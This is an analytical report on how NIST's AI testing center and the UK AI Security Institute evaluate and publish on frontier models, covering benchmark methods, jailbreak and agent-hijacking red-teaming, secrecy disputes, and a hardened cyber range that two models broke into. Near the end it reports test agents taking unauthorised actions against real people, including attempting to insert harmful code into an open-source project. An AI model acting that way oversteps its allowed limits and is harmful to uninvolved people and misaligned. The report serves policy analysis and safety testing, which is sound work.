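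Other evaluators' results support that ranking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also put GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at about the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that the model could build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the center's separate assessment of the model's hacking ability is useful.

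Z.ai's own scores are harder to compare. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company's description of the model, Z.ai ran ExploitBench with Anthropic's coding tool and credited the model with everything it achieved in any of three revisions of a task. This method never gives a lower score than averaging the three results would.

### How hard did the center look for the worst case?

The center mostly uses the same set-up for every model. In the V4 Pro evaluation, it controlled the agent software and the amount of text each model could use so that the scores would be comparable. An attacker would instead keep changing the prompts and tools until the model performed as well as it could.

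This is good measurement practice, but it can underestimate what a model can do. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until the center used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. The center's scores on SWE-bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and limits on text. A low score is more serious in hacking than in software engineering, because it could lead officials to think a dangerous model was safe.

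The center was more thorough in removing safeguards that could hide an American model's abilities. In the hacking tests for the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports, it ran the American models without their developers' extra filters. For the GLM-5.2 report, it left every model's trained-in refusals in place, so some failures might have been refusals. Refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model never refused any of the ten tasks that the center checked for them.

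The jailbreak tests were weaker. The center used public jailbreaks against GLM-5.2, although its own 2025 hijacking study had shown that tests with known attacks can be misleading. For the GLM-5.2 report, it searched for new attacks when testing hijacking but not when testing safeguards. A human red team might have got past the model's refusals fairly quickly.

The center has become much better at stating uncertainty. Its 2025 table for Kimi K2 Thinking had no margins of error, but its main 2026 reports include them. The Kimi K3 report also explains that the model's overall hacking score is less certain than the other scores because it rests on a single benchmark.

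Outsiders can repeat much of the work on open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2, copy the center's published settings and run ExploitBench. The center also released its improvements to AgentDojo. But it keeps its newer hijacking test, its safeguard questions and PortBench private because developers could train on them. Few outsiders could repeat the tests of unfiltered American models, because they would need the developers' permission.

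Even the center's own results vary a little between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the report of early July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. The difference is almost three times the standard error in the first report, and the second report does not explain it. The difference is too small to affect the ranking, but it suggests that changes in the set-up can shift scores by more than the stated margins.

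### Which models could it attack in public?

The hijacking study and the faults in OpenAI's agent suggest that NIST did produce competent attackers, though British red-teamers helped with the hijacking study. NIST can also learn from attackers it does not employ. It received the attacks from the Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 contestants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

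The center has published its fullest results on Chinese models. It can download and test these models without an agreement with DeepSeek or Z.ai, and it has no relationship with either company to protect. The reports are mostly careful comparisons of the models' abilities, with some adversarial testing. They are therefore better evidence that NIST's habits suit benchmarking than that those habits suit adversarial testing.

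American models appear in the same reports mainly for comparison, which has made some useful figures public. For example, the center's report on GLM-5.2 includes an ExploitBench score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. But that report contains no test of Mythos Preview's safeguards. The center's most striking published measurement of an American model's weakness is probably still the 81% from January 2025, for a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

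## What can be made public about the tests?

Most of what the NIST center has learned about American AI models is not public. Developers shared some of it in confidence, and NIST could lose their cooperation by publishing it. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the center to stop releasing its reviews of AI models, and President Trump ordered new classified tests that other agencies would lead.

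### What a research agreement keeps confidential

Under section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) protects two kinds of information.

One kind is the trade secrets and other confidential business information that a company brings to its work with a federal laboratory under a CRADA. The laboratory may not disclose this information, and the law sets no end date for that duty.

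The other kind is information the work produces. If results would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them, the laboratory's director may keep them private for up to five years, or longer in a few cases. The director can also choose to publish them. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, for example, came out of a CRADA with the center.

These rules affect requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Before then, agencies often had to show that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Now the exemption applies if the company keeps the information private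 and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Exemption 4 applies less clearly to measurements made by NIST's own staff, because no company supplied them. If the measurements were made under a CRADA, the five-year rule lets NIST withhold them for up to that long. Suppose a developer explains its filter to NIST under a CRADA, and the two sides then find that the filter misses 30% of dangerous requests. If a journalist asks how the filter works and how often it fails, NIST must refuse to describe the filter but can choose whether to release the 30% figure. If NIST withholds the figure for the full five years, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

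The five-year rule may not cover the most important tests, however, because the center's agreements to test developers' models are probably all memoranda of understanding rather than CRADAs. A journalist might therefore have a better legal claim to those results. NIST could still argue that a score reveals something about the model that the developer keeps private. Federal employees also have good reason to be cautious, because they can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authorization.

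The original memoranda apparently allowed publication without requiring it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency about testing. But the center published a report on one model from each company within four months of signing.

### More than 40 tests and eight reports

In May 2026, NIST announced that the center had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Some secondary accounts wrongly say that NIST published all of them. The table shows the reports the center had published by early December 2026 whose main subject was a particular model or group of models.

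| Published | Models | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | US |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | US |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
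| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

Two of the eight reports are about American models and six are about Chinese ones. The eight don't include the January 2025 study of hijacking attacks on an agent running on Claude, an American model, because it was mainly about how to test agents.

Only the first five reports existed when NIST gave its figure, so it had published at most about one evaluation in eight. The comparison is rough because NIST has not explained what it counts as one evaluation. The five reports cover seven models, so they would count as seven evaluations if NIST counts each model separately.

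The true share could also be lower. NIST mentioned the 40 directly after describing its agreements with developers, and called them "such evaluations". If that means only evaluations done under those agreements, the figure leaves out Chinese models, since the center has no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. NIST would then have published two of more than 40.

Some of this gap has innocent explanations. The center may have tested several versions of one model, which would hardly need separate reports, and a company may have dropped a model before release. The center's published reports on Chinese models also include scores for American models as comparisons. But it has not published a report mainly about an American model since January 2025, although American developers have released many since then.

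The public has learned a little more from the developers themselves, as when OpenAI described the two flaws in its agent that CyberScoop reported.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Even this small role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the order with a draft from May, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

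The agencies' first task was to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The order does not cover biology or chemistry, which the NIST center also tests.

The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number, but it directs the NSA director to make "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

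The sentence before that phrase mentions the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of assessments, so it isn't clear which of these the NSA director determines. The Federation of American Scientists takes the order to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, thinks it lets the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

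The Federation's interpretation fits the wording better, because the order uses "determine" for the threshold and the designation but not for sharing. If that interpretation is right, the order says only that sharing should happen "as appropriate", without specifying who decides what to share. Under either interpretation, the agencies have no duty to tell the public anything.

The third task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

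The 30 days come before a developer first gives a covered model to outside organizations, though people often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a bank and a power company on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 June, the government could start testing on 30 January, four months before the public gets it. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials had wanted only 14.

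The government's access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and intellectual property protections, and the order bars using the framework to create a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the definition was too narrow, because the benchmark is classified.

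### What exactly stopped in June?

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials had told the NIST center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

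The reported motive was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

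On 26 June Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to object. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center had publicly shown how Chinese models compare with American ones and where DeepSeek's models were insecure. All the published tests he cited were of Chinese models.

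Three weeks later, on 17 July, the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 as a summary and a full 21-page report (CAISI, 2026), so it was still releasing technical details. The reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed on 23 July and 17 September. NIST, NSA and CISA issued their incident practices in October, and NIST released the draft on uplift in November.

The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported on 8 November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Later, the same story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says more narrowly that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. This narrower claim could well be accurate if those systems were American.

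The dates rule out a complete halt, at least after the middle of July. Perhaps the instruction applied only to American models, or to models that the government reviews under the order. Or it might have applied to all models at first, and officials later allowed reports on Chinese ones. Neither NIST nor the White House appears to have published the instruction, so it is hard to say which explanation is right.

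The subject of the tests does not explain what the center could release. The joint UK AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 is entirely about hacking, the ability that most worried the White House, and the GLM-5.2 report even gives hacking scores for named American models. The text of the Kimi K3 report refers to the best American models only as a group, which might reflect greater caution, but one report is weak evidence.

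It is also unclear how much the public lost. No report mainly about an American model has come out since June, but none had come out in the previous 16 months either. The instruction may have stopped reports that the center was about to publish, but it did not end a regular series.

The center's NIST page lists no new model assessments between 17 September and early December. That might be a second pause, though the center had also gone about five months without a new assessment before its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

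### The framework and the lawsuit

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August and that talks on next steps were under way. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, its testing metrics or the date when companies would begin using it.

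Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, filed a FOIA request on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, along with the Commerce and Treasury departments. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group calling the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

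The government answered quickly, but nearly everything in the first batch of 132 pages was blacked out, according to the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He learned little from it except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse. On 30 October the national cyber director's office refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement with the group.

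The office did supply a Vaughn index, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal grounds. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged communications |
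| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The index lists no record described as the clearinghouse's terms. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. After three months, the public had learned the framework's title, date and length.

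The first email came five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was apparently clearing companies for early access before it had finished writing the rules.

Even if Protect Democracy wins, the public may not learn much about the NIST center's tests. The group asked for the rules of the new review, not for the results of past evaluations. Within the Commerce Department, the October letter covered the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, rather than NIST.

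### When is secrecy justified?

Some findings, such as working jailbreaks, are dangerous in themselves. The NSA may also build test tasks around software flaws that nobody else knows about, and publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to fail them so that the government doesn't designate it.

These are good reasons to keep attacks and test questions secret, but they apply much less to scores. The center published detailed hacking results for Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, a step that would let anyone remove the model's safeguards. It would be odd if similar figures were too dangerous to publish for a closed American model that is already on sale. The GLM-5.2 report had already ranked three of the best American models on ExploitBench, which weakens the objection that these models are better at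 hacking and so criminals would gain more from knowing which one to jailbreak.

Developers' fear of exposure is a different problem. A report on an unreleased model would give competitors advance notice of it, and a finding of weak safeguards could drive away customers or be used in a lawsuit. If NIST published such findings without permission, some developers might stop giving it versions of their models without safeguards, and the public might then get more reports based on worse tests.

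Both concerns shrink with time. A model's abilities are no longer much of a commercial secret once customers can use it, and a security flaw is less dangerous after the developer has fixed it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the company first and publish after a set period, such as 90 days. The center could ask AI developers to accept publication after a similar delay, but it would need an exception for flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which are common in AI models. For those, the center could say how serious the flaw is without explaining how to exploit it.

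The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The framework presumably explains how a developer takes part and what the government may do with the model. Some of this might reveal the classified threshold, but the government says it can't separate out any part that is safe to release, which is surprising for seven pages of rules for private companies. A judge can check that claim, because FOIA allows courts to read withheld records in private.

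Secrecy about the rules also makes favouritism hard to detect. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), written for Protect Democracy, says the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access. The claim about releases goes too far, at least on paper, because the order creates no power to block them. The claim about customers has more support, since developers learn from the withheld emails which partners the government has cleared. There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company that fails to get early access cannot tell whether it was treated fairly.

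### What outsiders could have checked

The Federation of American Scientists' main complaint about the classified benchmark is that nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch their mistakes. One easy mistake would be to use too few tasks. Suppose the NSA set the threshold at 50% of the tasks on a hacking test, and a model's true success rate was 45%. If the test had 40 independent tasks, the model would have nearly a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 400 tasks, the chance would be about 2.5%. A statistician who knew the threshold and the number of tasks could quickly spot this problem without seeing the questions.

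With this kind of detail in the center's published reports, readers could decide how far to trust the conclusions. They could see that three benchmarks carried half the weight in the comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, and that GLM-5.2's score on one test changed between two reports. A more serious example from NIST's own history is Dual_EC_DRBG. Microsoft's researchers could warn about its possible back door only because the design was public.

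Experts inside the government can do some of this checking. The NSA has very good experts, and the order requires its director to consult other agencies. But they all work for the same president. If officials softened an unpublished finding, as some critics fear, the public would have no original version to compare it with.

Customers also lose useful information when test results aren't published. A hospital deciding whether to run a DeepSeek model on its own servers can use the center's reports. But if it is choosing between two American models, it has to rely on the developers' claims and on other testers, even if the government has tested both models thoroughly.

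### NIST's habits and the White House's decisions

NIST's culture is only partly to blame for this secrecy. NIST's face recognition tests are also voluntary, yet NIST made publication a condition of entry. The center does not seem to have asked AI developers for the same condition, or at least has not obtained it, partly because NIST relies on agreement.

The White House is responsible for most of the changes in 2026. The president gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the lead on testing for hacking ability and classified the benchmark. His officials reportedly ordered the pause in the center's reports, and the national cyber director's office withheld the framework. NIST's director could presumably have objected in private, but he could not overrule them.

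The lack of reports on American models since January 2025 is harder to explain. Collaboration with developers cannot be the whole reason, because the same kind of agreement allowed two such reports in late 2024. The Trump administration then told the center to study Chinese models and renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps with stricter terms on publication. Money may also matter, since the center gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News, and a small staff might reasonably put testing ahead of public reports.

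Even if the June pause ended, developers might still object to making the American results public, and White House officials might be able to block a report that the developers had approved. NIST could at least clarify which obstacle matters more by publishing its agreements with the five developers, leaving out any technical details that need protection.

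## How does the UK AI Security Institute work differently?

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, which it named, had broken into its best-defended test network without human help. The NIST center has not published a report mainly about an American model for almost two years. But neither body can demand a model, and UK AISI tests OpenAI's unreleased products only because OpenAI lets it. The two bodies differ more in their origins, funding and political backing than in their legal position.

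### A team of researchers inside government

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a team to work on the most capable AI models, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it, and it began with almost no specialists. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced its own institute the same week but put it inside NIST, where it inherited more than a century of established habits that the British team did not have.

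The institute hired researchers first. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, came to lead its research, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such researchers know how developers train models and which tricks improve a model's score, so a company would find it hard to mislead them. But they may also have friends at the companies they test, or want to work there again.

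The institute's official purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The NIST center's mission, by contrast, is to be industry's main point of contact. The British testers therefore work mainly for ministers who want to know how serious the risks are, though that doesn't make the testers hostile to companies.

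The institute changed its name in February 2025, four months before the American one did. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its teams also study safeguards, how to keep models under human control, and how chatbots persuade people. The institute has published large experiments on persuasion in *Science*.

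The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in its 2025 to 2026 accounts that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute's website still lists it as part of that department, but Computer Weekly reported that a minister, Ruth Anderson, had said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

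### Eight times the money

The NIST center's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. This implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million.

The gap is likely to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. Even if the government spreads that over four years, the extra £30 million a year would be about four times the NIST center's whole allocation.

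The budget comparison probably exaggerates the difference in testing capacity. UK AISI spends part of its money on grants to outside researchers, while the NIST center can borrow experts from the rest of NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the NSA without paying for all of them itself. The totals of completed work are also closer than the budgets. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by about the time the NIST center had completed more than 40 evaluations. But an evaluation could be anything from an afternoon of benchmarking to a month of attacks on a model, so these totals are a poor measure of how thorough either body was.

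### Software that anyone can use

UK AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it for free in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets out how the model may work on them, and a scorer that grades the results.

Suppose a tester has 50 hacking puzzles, each with a hidden piece of text that proves the model solved it. The dataset contains the puzzles and the correct answers. The solver gives the model a command line and, say, 100 turns to use it. The scorer checks whether the model found the hidden text. Inspect can run the model's commands in an isolated environment, and it logs each step so a researcher can later check whether the model solved the puzzle or looked up the answer.

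A tester can test a different model by changing only the model setting. Another laboratory can download the same test, keep the dataset and scorer, and write a better solver to see whether the score rises. Much of the difficulty in comparing AI tests comes from small differences in set-up, and shared software removes some of those differences.

DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations". The department has an interest in praising its own institute, but the NIST center's staff did adapt AgentDojo, their test for agent hijacking, to work with Inspect. The software has therefore served part of the purpose of a standard for test methods, without a formal vote. It does not specify which tests a developer should run or what score is dangerous.

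### From puzzles to whole networks

The institute has had to make its hacking tests much harder. Its staff began by adapting public "capture the flag" hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they moved on to building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented a defender's monitoring poorly.

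The puzzles also became much easier for models. No model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that the British and American testers later used to test Kimi K3. That network is undefended, so finishing it does not show that a model could do much against a company with good security.

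UK AISI staff have also used these methods on their own systems, directing an AI model to attack a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, fixed it, and published an account. They ran the test partly to see first-hand what a capable model can do in a defended system, which is hard to learn from developers' reports.

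### The Zero Energy test

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its security design. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote that it wanted to know whether a model could find its own route through a company network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in.

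The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts, for corporate work, managing systems, and research. Each has its own Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who may log in to which computers. The company has a dedicated workstation for its most powerful administrator accounts, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs software that looks for malicious programs.

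Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with a standard set of hacking tools but no password for any of the company's Windows accounts. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part, and the testers gave it no hints about how to do so. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password, and on many Windows systems an intruder can log in with the hash alone. The tests ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

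The table gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve independent runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate in this set-up is at least about 78%. The result for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less certain because some runs did not finish, and those might have been the harder ones.

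The models' methods worried the testers as much as the score did. The models formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### A mistake in the router

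The institute had misconfigured the network's router. A model was supposed to start outside the network, take over one of the company's outward-facing machines, and work inwards from there. The mistake let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could reach the protected systems without completing the first stage.

Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold, such as an employee's infected laptop, than about an outsider attacking over the internet. Still, real companies misconfigure routers too, and nobody told the models about this flaw, so they deserve some credit for finding it, as a human red team would.

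Other conditions favoured the attacker. No human or AI team watched the alarms or responded to intrusions. The testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes stored login secrets harder to steal, because it didn't work well in a simulated network. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. However, the institute noted that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better agent software or a human adviser.

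The newer models are clearly much better at hacking. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the advantages GPT-6.2 Astra had in this test cannot explain the whole result. But the result does not show that Astra can break into any company for $168.

UK AISI published all of this, including its own mistake, and named the models. Its staff spent four days in November testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and published the results less than three weeks after finishing. OpenAI had already released the model by then, so customers could use it for about two weeks before seeing the results, though with safeguards that the test had left out.

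The report does not prove that the institute would publish a finding a developer disliked. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its own "Critical" rating for hacking ability, and the institute said its results supported that rating for both models. A published result that contradicted a developer's safety claims would be much stronger evidence of independence.

### The two bodies compared

The table sets out the main differences and similarities.

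| | UK AISI | The NIST center |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Help governments understand the risks of advanced AI | Serve as industry's main contact for testing, evaluate security risks and support standards |
| Who writes the tests | Its own staff, with help from firms such as SpecterOps | Its own staff, other agencies and partners such as Scale AI |
| Who runs them | Its own staff | Its own staff, sometimes with experts from other agencies |
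| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| Publication | Names American and Chinese models, but chooses which results to release | Has published almost entirely on Chinese models since early 2025 |
| Guidance and standards | Free software and research, with a newer role in international standards | Draft guidelines and zero drafts, with NIST's experience on standards committees |
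| Ties to security agencies | Works with the NCSC and other national security experts | Chairs an interagency taskforce, while the NSA helps lead a separate classified review |

The UK institute and the NIST center work more alike than the usual contrast between British testers and American standard-writers suggests. The NIST center also has its own staff who attack models to test them, as its hijacking study showed. The two bodies have tested models together since 2024. Both also run public benchmarks and study Chinese models that anyone can download.

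Their findings on those models are fairly close. UK AISI put the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. The NIST center estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2's hacking and eight for V4 Pro's overall ability. Similar results from partly different tests are more convincing than either government's results alone, but the two share staff contacts and software, so they could also share some mistakes.

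UK AISI also convenes partners and funds some outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which uses more than £15 million from several governments, charities and companies to give grants to outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, is one of the partners. The NIST center relies more on research agreements and NIST's consortium, but both bodies need expertise that they cannot get through hiring.

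### Culture, money or politics?

Money is a good explanation for the difference in test environments. At the median costs, the 23 successful Zero Energy runs would have used less than $7,000 worth of AI. The main expense was paying people to build the network. Ten specialists working for five months, at $150,000 a year each, would have cost about $625,000. That is less than 1% of the British budget but more than 6% of the American one. It would pay for a single range, which the best models beat the first time it was used.

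Funding doesn't explain whose models are named in published results. Writing up a result takes little extra work once a model has been tested, and staff at the NIST center have found time to write detailed reports on Chinese models.

NIST's culture doesn't convincingly explain that either, since its face recognition reports name the companies. The culture probably does more to explain how the staff spend their time. An agency that exists to help others measure things will naturally write guidance on statistics and uplift studies, while a new team of AI researchers will start by writing software and attacking models. The Americans' preference for giving every model the same set-up also looks like NIST's influence, though the British do this too when they want to compare models.

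Political direction is the explanation that best fits the publication record. After the change of president, the NIST center stayed in the same parent agency and did similar testing, but its public reports shifted to Chinese models. White House officials later reportedly told it to pause publication. In Britain, the political pressure has been to publish. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked UK AISI to publish a letter it had written to brief him on the growing risks.

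According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him in the letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The NIST center seems unlikely to publish such a letter under its present instructions.

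This explanation is incomplete. American developers may have asked for more confidentiality from a government that could one day regulate them. Most of the leading developers are also American, so a damaging report on one of them would hurt a British government less than an American one that wants its companies to dominate the world market.

If Congress gave the NIST center $80 million a year and changed nothing else, the center could probably build ranges as good as Zero Energy, but the public might still not learn how American models performed on them.

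### What the British model lacks

UK AISI has no legal power to obtain a model, delay a release or require a fix. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes Burnham asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they may decline. Westminster Brief records that when an MP suggested in Parliament that voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient, the minister pointed to rules on how AI is used and to new powers over unregulated chatbots. Those measures don't give the institute's testers access to unreleased models, though they may well protect users.

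So far the developers have mostly cooperated. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a British tester has less leverage than an American one if a developer stops cooperating. An American company risks less by offending the British government than by offending its own, and it might decide that one government test is enough.

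The British government also wants other things from the companies whose products UK AISI tests. The Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply up to £200 million in AI model credits to a new biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from UK AISI. The credits may do a lot of good, but they give ministers another reason to stay on friendly terms with both companies. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

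UK AISI also chooses how open to be. When it first published test results, in May 2024, it used colour names for five models to hide who had made them. It now names many models, though no law requires it to, and readers cannot tell how the published results compare with the unpublished ones. The Zero Energy report covers only OpenAI's models, so it does not show that they are the most dangerous. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

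Moving the institute into the prime minister's office could increase this dependence. Like an American center that answers to the White House, the institute might soften its findings under a leader who wanted less outspoken advice than Burnham does.

Running tests in-house has its own dangers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports that between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 hacking test runs by the institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The worst of the 19 was an attempt to insert harmful code into an open-source software project.

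UK AISI explained that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as testers commonly do, so the agents had not escaped. That explanation is honest but not very comforting, since the outsiders had not agreed to take part. The institute told GitHub, the platform involved, before publishing its account. A regulator would probably expect a company that did this to explain why it had not limited the agents' connections to an approved list, a precaution the American incident guidance recommended three months later.

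The institute has less influence than NIST on written standards. The British Standards Institution, rather than UK AISI, represents Britain in ISO and IEC. Companies around the world use NIST's documents in their security programmes, and a buyer can cite one in a contract much more easily than it could cite a research post about a simulated network.

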